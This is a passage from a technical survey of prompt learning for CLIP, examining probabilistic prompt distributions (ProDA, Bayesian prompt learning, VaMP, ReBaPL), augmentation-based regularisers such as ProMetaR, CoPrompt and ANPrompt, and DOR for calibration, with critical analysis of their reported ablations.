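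The penalty can be at its minimum while zʳ still contains class information. Suppose there are two classes, and u is a direction at right angles to both class vectors. If zʳ equals u for every image of one class and −u for every image of the other, both class vectors have a similarity of zero with zʳ. CLIP then gives each class a probability of one half, which minimises the penalty, yet the true label can still be read from the sign of zʳ along u. This is possible because the penalty constrains few directions. With EuroSAT's five base classes, equal similarities impose only four conditions on a vector of 512 numbers. Training a separate classifier to predict the true labels from zʳ, and testing it on new images, would show how much class information remains.

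## Learning a distribution over prompts

CoOp learns a single prompt, although many others may fit the same few training images equally well and give different predictions for novel classes. Probabilistic methods instead learn a distribution over prompts. They sample prompts from it during training, and most average the predictions from several samples at test time. The best-known method, Bayesian prompt learning, had an average accuracy of 74.94 per cent on novel classes, compared with 63.22 for CoOp. Its ablations suggest that, on most datasets, the way it trains the prompt matters more than averaging predictions.

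### ProDA: a Gaussian over class vectors

A distribution can describe either the prompt vectors that enter the text encoder or the class vectors that come out of it. In *Prompt Distribution Learning*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2022) chose the class vectors, which they could model with a Gaussian. Their method, ProDA, learns K prompts at once, so each class has K class vectors. According to *Probabilistic Prompt Learning for Dense Prediction* (2023), ProDA then computes the mean and variance of these vectors and treats the class vectors w as draws from a Gaussian with that mean and variance.

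Training then minimises

−log E[ p(y | x, w) ],

where E averages over the draws. This average has no simple formula, so Lu and colleagues minimise an upper bound. One such bound follows from rewriting the softmax. Let Δₖ be the similarity of class k minus that of the correct class, divided by τ. The probability of the correct class is 1/S, with S = Σₖ exp(Δₖ), and the average of 1/S is never less than 1 divided by the average of S. If Δₖ is Gaussian with mean mₖ and variance vₖ, the average of exp(Δₖ) is exp(mₖ + vₖ/2). Therefore

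−log E[ p(y | x, w) ] ≤ log Σₖ exp(mₖ + vₖ/2).

With no variance, the right-hand side is CoOp's cross-entropy. Variance has the same effect as raising each rival class's score by vₖ/2. Suppose the correct class leads its only rival by 0.02 in cosine similarity, with τ = 0.01, so m = −2 and the loss is 0.127. If that lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.01, then v = 1 and the bound rises to log(1 + exp(−1.5)), or 0.201. The bound therefore increases when the gaps between the correct class's score and its rivals' scores vary from prompt to prompt, but not when a change of prompt shifts every class's score equally.

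This penalty alone would favour K identical prompts, so ProDA adds a term that keeps them diverse. At test time, ProDA uses only the mean class vectors, which makes the classifier deterministic and as fast as CoOp's. With one labelled image per class, ProDA improved on handwritten prompts by a relative 9.1 per cent, averaged over twelve datasets.

### A random offset for the whole prompt

Derakhshani, Sanchez and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Prompt Tuning Improves Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, put the distribution at the input. They published a revised version in 2023 under the name Bayesian prompt learning. The method adds one random vector r to every vector of a CoOp prompt:

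(v₁ + r, v₂ + r, …, v_M + r, cₖ).

In the conditional version, a small network like CoCoOp's Meta-Net takes the features of image x and outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each of the 512 coordinates of the offset r. The unconditional version learns one mean and one standard deviation per coordinate, shared by all images. In both versions, the learned distribution q over r is Gaussian and is the posterior. The prior p is a standard normal distribution.

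The training objective comes from the probability of the correct label, averaged over the prior:

p(y | x) = ∫ p(y | x, r) p(r) dr = E_q[ p(y | x, r) p(r) / q(r | x) ].

The second form multiplies and divides by q, so that the average runs over draws from the posterior. Because the logarithm is concave, the log of an average is at least the average of the logs, which gives the variational bound

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[ log p(y | x, r) ] − KL(q(r | x) ‖ p(r)).

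Training maximises the right-hand side. The first term is CoOp's negative cross-entropy, averaged over noisy prompts, and the second penalises moving the posterior away from the prior.

Gradient descent also has to find out how the loss changes with μ and σ, and a random draw hides that. The reparameterisation trick is to draw noise ε from a standard normal distribution and compute

r = μ + σε.

The randomness now comes from ε, which does not depend on anything learned. A small increase in μ changes r by the same amount, and a small increase in σ changes r by ε times as much, so gradients pass through to both.

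At test time, the method draws K offsets and averages the K predicted probabilities. This gives a different result from using the mean offset once, because the text encoder is nonlinear. With 50 classes and 20 draws, the conditional version needs 1,000 text encodings for every test image, while CoCoOp needs 50. The unconditional version can encode its draws once and reuse them for all images.

### What the penalty pulls towards

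For one coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence from a standard normal distribution is

KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

With μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this is ½ (0.25 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386), or about 0.44. The mean contributes 0.125 of that and the narrow width 0.318. The penalty is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1.

The penalty therefore pulls the average offset towards zero, which would make the prompt the same for every image, and the noise towards a standard deviation of one. Minimising cross-entropy usually reduces the noise, because disturbing a prompt that already fits the training images doesn't improve the fit. Without the penalty, σ could shrink until the distribution was a single prompt again. Much of the penalty's effect may come from keeping the noise from vanishing. PAC-Bayes bounds contain the same trade-off between the width of the distribution and training error.

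The divergence does not include the vectors v₁ to v_M, so they can move freely, and the penalty does not anchor the prompt to CLIP as KgCoOp's does. The prior is also a poor guess about which prompts work. Derakhshani and colleagues measured 7.7 per cent accuracy on novel aircraft classes with an offset drawn from the prior, and 33.0 per cent with one drawn from the learned distribution.

If all 512 coordinates had a mean and a standard deviation of 0.5, the divergence penalty would total about 227, far more than a typical cross-entropy loss. A Bayesian treatment of one prompt for a whole dataset counts the divergence once, which for 160 training images is about 1.4 per image. The bound above counts it in full for every image. This is correct for the conditional version, where each image has its own offset, but not for the unconditional version, which has only one distribution. If the unconditional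 version were trained with the full divergence for every image, the prompt would probably learn very little.

### Higher novel accuracy, sometimes at a high price

That is close to what happened. Averaged over eleven datasets with sixteen shots, Derakhshani and colleagues report:

| Method | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.34 | 74.22 | 71.70 |
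| CoOp | 82.69 | 63.22 | 71.66 |
| CoOp with a random offset | 71.98 | 74.76 | 73.34 |
| CoCoOp | 80.47 | 71.69 | 75.83 |
| ProDA | 81.56 | 72.30 | 76.65 |
| CoCoOp with a random offset | 80.10 | 74.94 | 77.43 |

The unconditional version recovered all the novel-class accuracy that CoOp had lost, but it lost 10.71 points of CoOp's 13.35-point gain on base classes. On flowers, its base accuracy was 72.97%, compared with 72.08% for zero-shot CLIP and 97.60% for CoOp. A prompt that learns so little about the task is unlikely to overfit it, so this result is weak evidence that modelling uncertainty reduces overfitting.

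The conditional version is more impressive because it raised CoCoOp's novel accuracy by 3.25 points and lowered base accuracy by only 0.37. Most of the average gain in novel accuracy comes from the satellite-image and aircraft datasets. *Supplementary material for Bayesian Prompt Learning for Image-Language Model Generalization* (2023) reports that the method beats zero-shot CLIP on novel classes in seven of the eleven datasets.

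The ProDA figures are less certain than the others. Derakhshani and colleagues reimplemented the method, and *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (2023) reused their numbers because ProDA's code had not been released.

The advantage nearly disappears when the prompt is applied to other datasets. After training on ImageNet, the conditional version averaged 65.95 on the ten other datasets, against 65.74 for CoCoOp. The unconditional version improved more on CoOp, with 65.51 against 63.88, but CoOp had scored below zero-shot CLIP. The conditional version beat CoCoOp on all four ImageNet variants, by 0.16 to 0.82 points.

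Derakhshani and colleagues also tuned the number of draws K and the number of epochs for each dataset. K ranged from 5 for human actions to 40 for pets and textures, and the number of epochs ranged from 10 to 60, while CoCoOp used ten throughout. Choosing such settings takes labelled data beyond the sixteen shots, and if any of it came from novel classes, the comparison with CoCoOp would be unfair. Longer training can't explain all of the gains, however, because the method used ten epochs on aircraft and textures, as CoCoOp did, and still gained 11.29 and 4.80 points on their novel classes.

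### Noise, penalty or averaging?

The conditional method differs from CoCoOp in at least three ways that could raise novel accuracy: it trains with noise, it adds the KL penalty, and it averages many predictions at test time. The averaging is the easiest to isolate, because one can train the model once and then change only the offsets at test time. Derakhshani and colleagues did this on the novel classes of five datasets, with one random seed:

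| Offset used at test time | DTD | Flowers102 | EuroSAT | FGVCAircraft | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draw from the prior | 26.6 | 36.1 | 50.0 | 7.7 | 48.8 |
| The mean offset, no noise | 59.8 | 73.5 | 59.9 | 34.1 | 76.5 |
| One draw from the posterior | 56.4 | 72.3 | 64.5 | 33.0 | 75.6 |
| Average of 10 draws | 61.6 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 34.4 | 77.0 |

The mean offset beat a single random draw on four of the five datasets. Averaging ten draws compensated for the noise of a single draw but improved little on the mean offset, gaining 1.8 points on textures, 0.5 on human actions, 0.3 on aircraft and nothing on flowers.

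EuroSAT is the exception, with a gain of 13.7 points. Even one random draw beat the mean, so the mean offset must have been an unusually bad choice for these classes. EuroSAT has only five novel classes, and confusing a single pair can lower accuracy by many points. The gain may be an accident of one training run, so the experiment is worth repeating with several seeds.

Without EuroSAT, the mean offset alone beats CoCoOp's published accuracy by 4.7 points on average, and averaging adds another 0.65. More than half of the 4.7 comes from aircraft, but the mean offset is ahead on all four datasets. So the trained network provides most of the benefit without any sampling at test time. A user who wanted to save compute could use the mean offset, which needs the same compute as CoCoOp, and lose little accuracy on most datasets.

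Accuracy levelled off after about 10 draws in the 2022 experiments and about 20 in the 2023 ones. The 2023 experiments also included a plain ensemble of prompts, without a learned distribution. It helped on some datasets more than on others, so averaging evidently helps by itself, but not reliably.

A figure in the supplementary material shows that, for two classes of human action, the similarity between image and text falls as the draws get further from the mean prompt, and rises again when the text features of several draws are averaged. Geometry guarantees some rise. The average of several unit vectors has length at most one, and cosine similarity divides by that length, so the cosine of the averaged vector is at least as large as the average of the separate cosines, provided that average is positive. The same holds for wrong classes, so a higher similarity with the right class does not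 imply that averaging improves the prediction.

That leaves noise and the KL penalty, which these experiments do not separate. They are hard to separate even in principle, because the penalty determines how much noise remains. One useful run would fix σ at its learned values and drop the penalty. If accuracy held up, noise alone would be enough. Another would remove the noise and penalise only the mean offset. The penalty would then reduce to ½μ² per coordinate, which is an ordinary penalty on how much the prompt depends on the image and needs no Bayesian explanation.

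### Other distributions and other priors

A Gaussian around one prompt with a prior centred on zero is more convenient than well motivated, and later work has varied every part of it. *Patch-Prompt Aligned Bayesian Prompt Tuning* generates random prompts separately for each class and aligns them with image patches. Its HM was higher than the reimplemented ProDA's on nine of eleven datasets. *A Retrospect to Multi-prompt Learning across Vision and Language* (2023) draws prompts from an energy-based distribution defined by the vision-language model itself. *Modeling Variants of Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2025) models the variety of handwritten templates with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a Gaussian code and reconstructs the input from that code. Only the templates pass through the autoencoder, so the class name stays intact.

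*Make Prompts Adaptable* (2024) makes the prior depend on the data and allows the posterior to have several modes, or separate regions of good prompts. A single Gaussian can cover only one such region well. The method's reported aim is to adapt text features to both seen and unseen images without sacrificing performance on either, but in a later comparison table its accuracy is only 65.8 on novel classes and 83.0 on base classes. Its base accuracy on ImageNet and food in that table is also lower than zero-shot CLIP's, which is odd for a trained prompt, so the figures may come from a different setup.

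The clearest answer to the problem of a bad prior comes from Kim, Ko and Park (2025), in *Bayesian Principles Improve Prompt Learning In Vision-Language Models*. They place the prior on the logits, the class scores before the softmax, and centre it on the pretrained model's own scores. In the simplest case, a Gaussian with standard deviation s, the prior adds a penalty of

(learned score − CLIP's score)² / (2s²)

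for each class. This is an anchor on predictions, like those of ProGrad and PromptSRC, derived from a different starting point. It pulls towards something that is known to work on novel classes, which a standard normal offset does not.

### VaMP: random prompts at several layers

*VaMP* (Cheng and Han, 2025) extended the conditional approach to prompts in many layers. Each of seven or nine text layers has its own small network, which outputs the mean and standard deviation of that layer's prompt vectors for each image. The image encoder also has learned prompts, but these are fixed after training. At test time, VaMP averages ten draws.

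VaMP also learns its prior. It averages CLIP's image features over the training images of each class, and another set of networks turns this average into the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian. The KL term then pulls the prompts for images of the same class towards a common distribution. A prior in the strict sense is fixed before training, but here training can lower the penalty by moving the prior towards the posterior, so the prior is better understood as a way of grouping prompts by class. Novel classes have no such prior, and test predictions use only the posterior, so the prior can benefit novel classes only through its effect on the networks during training.

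Cheng and Han added VaMP to MaPLe and to MMRL, a 2025 method that computes the tokens for both encoders from a shared set of learned vectors. They introduced its parts one at a time, which makes their ablation more informative than most:

| Version | Base, MaPLe | Novel, MaPLe | Base, MMRL | Novel, MMRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 82.28 | 75.14 | 85.68 | 77.16 |
| Text prompts computed from the image | 82.95 | 76.95 | 85.93 | 78.13 |
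| Random prompts, standard normal prior | 84.77 | 77.32 | 86.11 | 78.45 |
| Random prompts, class-based prior | 85.13 | 78.07 | 86.45 | 78.67 |

On novel classes, computing the prompts from the image improved accuracy by 1.81 points with MaPLe and 0.97 with MMRL. Making those prompts random added only 0.37 and 0.32 points respectively, and the class-based prior added 0.75 and 0.22. More than half of the total gain therefore comes from using the image, not from learning a distribution. The step from fixed to random prompts introduces the training noise, the KL penalty and the averaging together, so each may contribute even less on its own.

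With MaPLe, the random prompts raised base accuracy by 1.82 points, five times as much as they raised novel accuracy. A regulariser would normally raise novel accuracy more than base accuracy. The pattern looks more like the effect of averaging ten predictions.

The large contribution of image conditioning is surprising because, in the 2025 experiments on CoCoOp, Meta-Net did better with a fixed noise vector than with the image. Both results could be right, since VaMP's networks are larger and act at many layers, but the extra networks could also help for some reason other than the image. Giving VaMP's networks a fixed vector instead of the image would show which explanation is correct.

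With MMRL as its base, VaMP reached an HM of 82.37, slightly above DroPLe's 82.10. It beat MMRL on the novel classes of seven datasets and trailed it on four. After training on ImageNet, VaMP averaged 67.74 on the ten other datasets, compared with 67.25 for MMRL. Cheng and Han report an average of 61.73 on the four ImageNet variants, 1.20 above MMRL, but their four scores average 61.16, which reduces the lead to 0.57.

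### ReBaPL: sampling prompts during training

VaMP and Bayesian prompt learning attach a distribution to each image. Another approach is to sample from the posterior over a shared prompt, given the whole training set. One can do this by adding noise to gradient descent, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. If U(θ) is the loss summed over the training set, minus the log of the prior, the update is

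θ ← θ − α∇U(θ) + √(2α) ε,

where α is the step size and ε standard normal noise. The gradient pulls the prompt towards low loss and the noise spreads it out. In the long run, with small steps, the prompt visits each setting in proportion to exp(−U(θ)), which is the posterior.

A one-dimensional example shows why the noise has this size. Let U(θ) = θ²/2, so that exp(−U) is proportional to the standard normal density. The update becomes θ ← (1 − α)θ + √(2α) ε. After many steps, the variance V of θ satisfies V = (1 − α)²V + 2α, so V = 1/(1 − α/2). For small α this is nearly 1, the variance of a standard normal distribution.

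Bendou, Ezzahir and colleagues (2025), in *ReBaPL*, use a version of this update with momentum, which they add to MaPLe or MMRL. Their worry is that a sampler will stay near the first good prompt it finds, so they run it in cycles:

1. Start with a large step size and train without added noise to find a region of low loss.
2. As the step size falls, switch on the noise and save the prompt at the end of the cycle.
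3. Raise the step size again and start the next cycle, with an added force that pushes the prompt away from the one saved before.
4. At test time, average the predictions of all the saved prompts.

ReBaPL computes the force from the image features that two prompts produce on a batch of images, not from the distance between the prompt vectors. If d is the distance between the two sets of features, the force follows the negative gradient of 1/(d² + ε), where ε is now a small constant. The force is strongest when the two prompts produce nearly the same features.

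ReBaPL, run for three cycles of five epochs, raised MaPLe's novel accuracy from 75.03% to 76.08% and its base accuracy from 82.03% to 83.28% over eleven datasets and three seeds. It raised MMRL's novel accuracy from 76.52% to 77.44% and its base accuracy by 0.20 points. Bendou and colleagues reran both baselines on the same hardware, so these comparisons are cleaner than usual. Without the repulsive force, MaPLe's novel accuracy rose by only 0.44 points, so the force accounts for more than half of the gain.

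Most of the improvement here seems to come from averaging. On textures, a single saved prompt had an HM of about 67.5, almost the same as MaPLe without ReBaPL. Three cycles raised it to about 70.5 and ten to about 72. Saving five prompts from each cycle instead of one raised the HM on flowers only from 84.07 to 84.22. Prompts from the same cycle are presumably too similar for averaging to help much, as GalLoP's identical prompts were.

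This contrasts with Bayesian prompt learning, where the mean prompt alone gave most of the benefit. The two results are compatible because draws from one Gaussian surround a single solution and their average tends to resemble its centre, whereas ReBaPL's prompts come from separate stretches of training. ReBaPL also improved MaPLe's novel accuracy most on textures, by 4.10 points, so averaging probably has a smaller effect elsewhere.

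Extra training does not explain the gain, because MaPLe's novel accuracy on flowers fell from 73.33 to 70.90 when Bendou and colleagues trained it for fifteen epochs. The experiments do not include an ordinary ensemble of three MaPLe prompts from different random seeds. The baseline results already cover three seeds, so averaging those prompts' predictions would have needed no further training. If that ensemble had matched ReBaPL, neither the noise nor the repulsion would be necessary. ReBaPL also samples the weights that connect the two encoders' prompts, so its posterior covers millions of parameters. Three samples are very few for a posterior of that size, and ReBaPL may be closer to a well-designed ensemble than to full Bayesian inference.

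The paper appeared at CVPR in 2026, and work on Gaussian prompts has continued alongside it. ProCAP, for instance, gives its prompt tokens Gaussian means and variances. Abbas and colleagues combine a light KL penalty with a penalty on squared size, which suggests they wanted to keep the prior from holding back learning.

### Does a distribution give better confidence?

Papers on probabilistic prompts often claim better uncertainty estimates as well as better accuracy. Better estimates would be valuable because, according to *Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026), CoOp is overconfident on novel classes and KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes. The paper also lists Bayesian networks, ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, which keeps dropout on at test time, among the general remedies for poor calibration.

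Averaging predictions over several prompts should help somewhat with overconfidence. Suppose three prompts give a class probabilities of 99, 95 and 40 per cent. Their average is 78 per cent, lower than two of the three. The confidence of the averaged prediction, meaning its highest class probability, can never exceed the average confidence of the individual prompts. If the prompts agree on base classes and disagree on novel ones, averaging will reduce confidence on the novel classes, where CoOp is overconfident.

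Experiments are needed to show whether the sampled prompts do disagree on novel classes. In the conditional methods, a network trained only on base-class images sets the width of the distribution, and the loss does not train it to widen the distribution for an unfamiliar class. ProDA uses only the mean, so its predictions cannot reflect any disagreement between samples.

The main evaluations of Bayesian prompt learning, VaMP and ReBaPL report accuracy but not calibration error. Cheng and Han plot VaMP's posteriors for sample images, which are broad in the middle layers and narrower in the last. But a wide posterior is only useful as a measure of uncertainty if its predictions are wrong more often. Comparing the calibration error of the mean prompt with that of the averaged prediction would test whether averaging improves calibration. This should be done separately for base and novel classes,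 because the result could well differ between them. For a method that is already underconfident on base classes, as KgCoOp is, averaging would make calibration on those classes worse.

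## Random changes to words, images and class names

Training can also randomly change the images, class descriptions or list of class names at each step while the prompt stays deterministic. Test images all use the same finished prompt. Each change must preserve what the label refers to, or the prompt will be trained on a false label. A photograph of a beagle, for example, still shows a beagle after a left-right flip, so its label can stay.

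### Image augmentation

Image augmentation, the most familiar method, trains on randomly cropped, flipped or recoloured copies of the images and keeps their labels. Which changes are safe depends on the classes. *Prompt Tuning Vision Language Models with Margin Regularizer for Few-Shot Learning* (2025) shows poor copies of images of two aircraft, the Hawk T1 and the Boeing 747-400, that reduced generalisation. Aircraft models can differ in small details, which a crop or distortion may remove.

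Mixup changes the label as well. It blends two training images in a random proportion ρ:

x̂ = ρxᵢ + (1 − ρ)xⱼ, ŷ = ρyᵢ + (1 − ρ)yⱼ.

Mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels in the same proportions, so a blend of 70 per cent beagle and 30 per cent pug gets a label of 0.7 for beagle and 0.3 for pug. Manifold Mixup does the same with features inside the network. Park, Ko and Kim (2024), in *Prompt Learning via Meta-Regularization*, added each method to IVLP, which learns prompts in both encoders without regularisation. Averaged over eleven datasets, Mixup raised accuracy on base classes from 82.51 to 82.90 per cent but lowered it on novel classes from 73.36 to 71.45 per cent. Manifold Mixup raised accuracy on base classes by 1.06 points and lowered it on novel classes by 0.17.

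Blending makes the training images more varied, which helps the prompt generalise to new images of the base classes but not to other class names, because every label in a blend is still a base class.

### ProMetaR: artificial tasks

The same blends helped when Park and colleagues used them to judge a training step instead of as ordinary training images. After a normal update, their method, ProMetaR, does the following:

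1. Split the batch by class into a training part and a validation part.
2. Take a trial step on the training part, using the cross-entropy gradient and the gradient of an anchor like PromptSRC's.
3. Blend the features and labels of validation images with those of training images, which gives an artificial task.
4. Update the real prompt so that the trial step would do better on that task.

With v for the prompt, g for the cross-entropy gradient and g_reg for the anchor's, the trial step is

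v̂ = v − α(g + s ⊙ g_reg),

where ⊙ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. A small network computes s from the two gradients, and each of its entries lies between 0 and 1. The regulariser is therefore learned, in the sense that training decides how much of the anchor's pull to keep for each number in the prompt.

If the step is small, the validation loss after it is approximately

L_val(v) − α∇L_val · g − α∇L_val · (s ⊙ g_reg).

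The second term lowers the loss when the gradients from the two groups of classes agree, so ProMetaR favours prompts for which learning some classes also helps with others. This objective is closer than plain cross-entropy to the goal of generalising to novel classes, although training still uses only base classes. At test time, ProMetaR uses the prompt without the blending or the small network.

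| Version | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVLP | 82.51 | 73.36 | 77.66 |
| IVLP with an anchor of fixed weight | 83.96 | 75.70 | 79.62 |
| ProMetaR without artificial tasks | 84.27 | 75.06 | 79.40 |
| ProMetaR, tasks from blended images | 84.26 | 76.10 | 79.97 |
| ProMetaR, tasks from blended features | 84.39 | 76.93 | 80.49 |

The artificial tasks added 1.87 points on novel classes and almost nothing on base classes, which is what a regulariser against this kind of overfitting should do. Blending whole images had lowered IVLP's accuracy on novel classes by 1.91 points, but here it raised novel-class accuracy by 1.04 points. The trial step lowered IVLP's novel-class accuracy by 0.21 points when Park and colleagues used it without the anchor or the artificial tasks.

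The evidence for the learned regulariser is less convincing. Without artificial tasks, it did worse on novel classes than an anchor with a hand-tuned weight. The ablation does not include a run with artificial tasks and a fixed anchor, which would show whether the small network is needed. More than half of the average gain over IVLP on novel classes comes from two datasets, satellite images (14.11 points) and textures (8.74).

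### CoPrompt: different inputs for the tuned and frozen models

An ordinary anchor compares the tuned and frozen models on the same input. CoPrompt, which Roy and Etemad (2023), in *Consistency-Guided Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models*, built on MaPLe, gives them different inputs. The tuned model receives the image x and the learned prompt t for its class. The frozen model receives x′, a randomly cropped and flipped copy of the image, and s, a sentence about the class written by GPT-3, such as a description of what the object looks like. Training adds to the cross-entropy a multiple λ of

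L_cc = 2 − cos(g(s), g_p(t)) − cos(f(x′), f_p(x)),

where f and g are the frozen encoders and f_p and g_p the tuned ones. CoPrompt also trains adapters, two linear layers on top of each encoder. At test time it uses the tuned model with an unaltered image.

A random change has to preserve only the class, but the loss also rewards agreement between tuned and frozen features, and a tuned feature cannot match every changed copy of an image at once. Suppose the copies have frozen features f₁ to f_n, all of length one. A tuned feature u of length one has an average cosine similarity with them of u · f̄, where f̄ is their average, and this is greatest when u points along f̄. The random copies therefore replace a single target with the average of many, much as PromptSRC averages 60 templates for text.

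Roy and Etemad removed the parts in several combinations:

| Anchor | Altered inputs | Adapters | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 84.00 | 77.23 | 80.48 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 83.40 | 76.90 | 80.02 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 83.01 | 76.39 | 79.56 |
| Yes | No | No | 82.90 | 76.36 | 79.50 |
| No | No | Yes | 83.10 | 74.31 | 78.45 |
| No | No | No | 82.28 | 75.14 | 78.55 |

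Altering the inputs raised base accuracy by 0.99 points and novel accuracy by 0.84. CoPrompt beats MaPLe by 2.09 points on novel classes, and 1.22 of those points came from anchoring without these changes.

Part of CoPrompt's benefit may not come from randomness. The HM was 80.09 when both models received the same text and 80.16 when both received the same image, so changing the text matters at least as much as changing the image. But a descriptive sentence is also a richer target than "a photo of a beagle". If GPT-3 writes much the same sentence every time, the text side of CoPrompt is a better fixed anchor rather than a random one. Using the same sentence throughout training would show whether randomness in the text helps.

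The changes to images are random, and their strength matters. RandAugment, which applies stronger distortions, gave an HM of 79.90, lower than using no augmentation. Roy and Etemad suggest that strong distortions move the image features away from the matching text.

The choice of λ has an effect of similar size. On ten of the eleven datasets, the published HM equals the best result among the seven values of λ in the paper's sensitivity test. Using λ = 8 everywhere would lower the average of the per-dataset HMs from 80.30 to 79.58, mostly because EuroSAT falls from 85.84 to 78.63. A user without labels for novel classes could not make these choices as well.

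*ProLoG* (Park, Han and Moon, 2026) replaced the random image changes with changes chosen for their meaning. It trains a prompt together with LoRA matrices. It takes the frozen text feature of a sentence like "An elephant is a four-legged mammal with a long trunk", subtracts the feature of "A photo of an elephant", and adds the difference to the frozen feature of an elephant photograph. The result is meant to represent an elephant whose legs and trunk are more evident, even if the photograph hides two of the legs. Training then keeps the tuned image features close to this altered feature. This relies on directions in CLIP's text space having the same meaning in its image space, which is only approximately true.

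### ANPrompt: mild changes to class descriptions

Gao, Zheng and Wang (2025), in *Robust Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models with Mild Semantic Noise*, argue that changes such as deleting words are too strong for prompt tuning. Their method, ANPrompt, draws two descriptions of the same class from a store of sentences written by language models. It encodes both with the frozen text encoder and combines them as

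f_w = f_m + αf_n,

where f_m comes from the main description, f_n from the "noise" description, and α = 0.001. The class must stay the same, while the wording may vary.

ANPrompt groups these features into five clusters and adds a multiple of the cluster centres to the five learned prompt vectors, which go into layers 6 to 12 of both encoders. A loss, WALoss, pulls together two sets of predictions, one from the tuned image and text features and the other from f_w and the average output of the image prompts. At test time, the score for each class is 70 per cent similarity with the tuned text feature and 30 per cent similarity with f_w, so ANPrompt also needs descriptions of the novel classes.

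ANPrompt averaged 86.15 on base classes and 77.70 on novel ones, for an HM of 81.70. Without the noisy text features, the HM was 81.27. Gao and colleagues also replaced their mild noise with stronger changes to the descriptions:

| Change to the description | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild noise (ANPrompt) | 86.15 | 77.70 | 81.70 |
| Masking words | 85.99 | 77.41 | 81.47 |
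| Replacing words with synonyms | 85.90 | 77.43 | 81.44 |
| Shuffling words | 85.90 | 77.16 | 81.29 |
| Deleting words | 85.97 | 76.94 | 81.21 |

All five lie within half a point of each other, and the four stronger changes lie within 0.2 points of using no noisy text. The result seems to depend little on how far a change moves the meaning. Shuffling moves the text features about six times as far as synonyms do by Gao and colleagues' measure (0.0573 against 0.0090), yet the HMs differ by only 0.15.

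ANPrompt's advantage probably does not come from noise, because with α = 0.001 there is hardly any. If both features have length one, adding 0.001f_n turns f_m by less than 0.06 degrees. Suppose, for illustration, that an image's similarities with the noise descriptions of two classes differ by 0.05. Because f_w counts for only 30 per cent of each score, the noise changes the gap between the two class scores by 0.3 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000015. At τ = 0.01, this changes the odds by about 0.15 per cent. The cluster centres that go into the prompt are also almost pure averages of ordinary class descriptions.

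Adding more noise lowered novel accuracy, to 76.84 at α = 0.01, 76.48 at α = 0.1 and 75.51 at α = 1. The smallest published value is α = 0.001, so there is no result for α = 0, which would keep the descriptions and remove only the noise. Going from 0.001 to 0.01 barely changes the features, so the 0.86-point drop between them may be variation between runs.

Other design choices had larger effects. Leaving f_w out of the test-time scores, which mix a tuned and a frozen classifier, lowered the HM by 1.91 points to 79.79, more than four times the effect of the noisy text. The choice of layers mattered even more. Novel accuracy was 72.64 with prompts in layers 1 to 3, 73.98 in layers 1 to 12, and 75.54 in layers 9 to 12, compared with 77.70 in layers 6 to 12. Base accuracy varied by only 0.6 points across all ten placements. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features in deeper layers having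 more abstract meanings. But each placement moves the learned vectors along with the noise, so the comparison shows which layers are best for the prompts as a whole, not for the noise alone.

ANPrompt's average also depends heavily on EuroSAT, where its accuracy on novel classes was 87.33 and MMRL's was 80.17. On the other ten datasets, MMRL's average accuracy on novel classes was slightly higher, at 76.86 against 76.73.

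### DOR: new nouns at every step

The last kind of random change affects which class names the anchor covers. *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and Wei, 2024) introduces Dynamic Outlier Regularization (DOR), mainly to improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

The distances between class vectors help explain why CoOp is overconfident on novel classes and KgCoOp is underconfident on base classes. In CoOp, cross-entropy pushes the class vectors apart, including those of novel classes. This widens the gaps between class scores and raises confidence, but accuracy rises only on base classes. KgCoOp's anchor keeps the vectors about as far apart as CLIP's, so confidence stays near CLIP's level while accuracy on base classes improves.

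DOR therefore anchors other names and leaves the base classes free. It works as follows:

1. Take the nouns in WordNet, a lexical database of more than 150,000 words, and remove the base classes.
2. Keep the 5,000 nouns whose frozen text features are most similar on average to those of the base classes. For aircraft, these include "airliner" and "jetliner".
3. At every training step, draw a random batch of these nouns and encode each one with the learned prompt and with the frozen model's handwritten prompt.
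4. Add to the cross-entropy a penalty of one minus the average cosine similarity between the two features.

The loss has the same form as NFL's, except that DOR keeps drawing new names from a large pool. DOR does not use the nouns at test time. Wang and colleagues report the following averages over eleven datasets, with the expected calibration error (ECE) in percentage points. The harmonic means here are calculated from the two accuracies, because the paper's "HM" columns contain ordinary averages.

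| Method | ECE, base | ECE, novel | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | HM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.58 | 4.61 | 69.49 | 74.32 | 71.82 |
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.58 | 82.97 | 61.74 | 70.80 |
| CoOp with DOR | 2.67 | 6.49 | 83.20 | 72.01 | 77.20 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 4.48 | 82.29 | 72.21 | 76.92 |
| KgCoOp with DOR | 6.07 | 3.99 | 82.13 | 73.14 | 77.37 |
| MaPLe | 2.75 | 5.46 | 82.11 | 73.89 | 77.78 |
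| MaPLe with DOR | 2.83 | 4.44 | 82.08 | 75.89 | 78.86 |

With CoOp, DOR more than halved the calibration error on novel classes and recovered about ten points of accuracy, without worsening results on base classes. For all eight other methods that Wang and colleagues tested, it also reduced the calibration error on novel classes but slightly increased it on base classes, so DOR does not completely remove the trade-off.

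Adjusting the temperature τ after training is simpler, but it does not correct calibration on both base and novel classes. When Wang and colleagues fitted τ on ImageNet, CoOp's calibration error fell to 7.96 on novel classes but rose to 8.25 on base classes. The error rose on base classes because a single temperature reduces confidence on all classes, and CoOp is overconfident only on novel ones.

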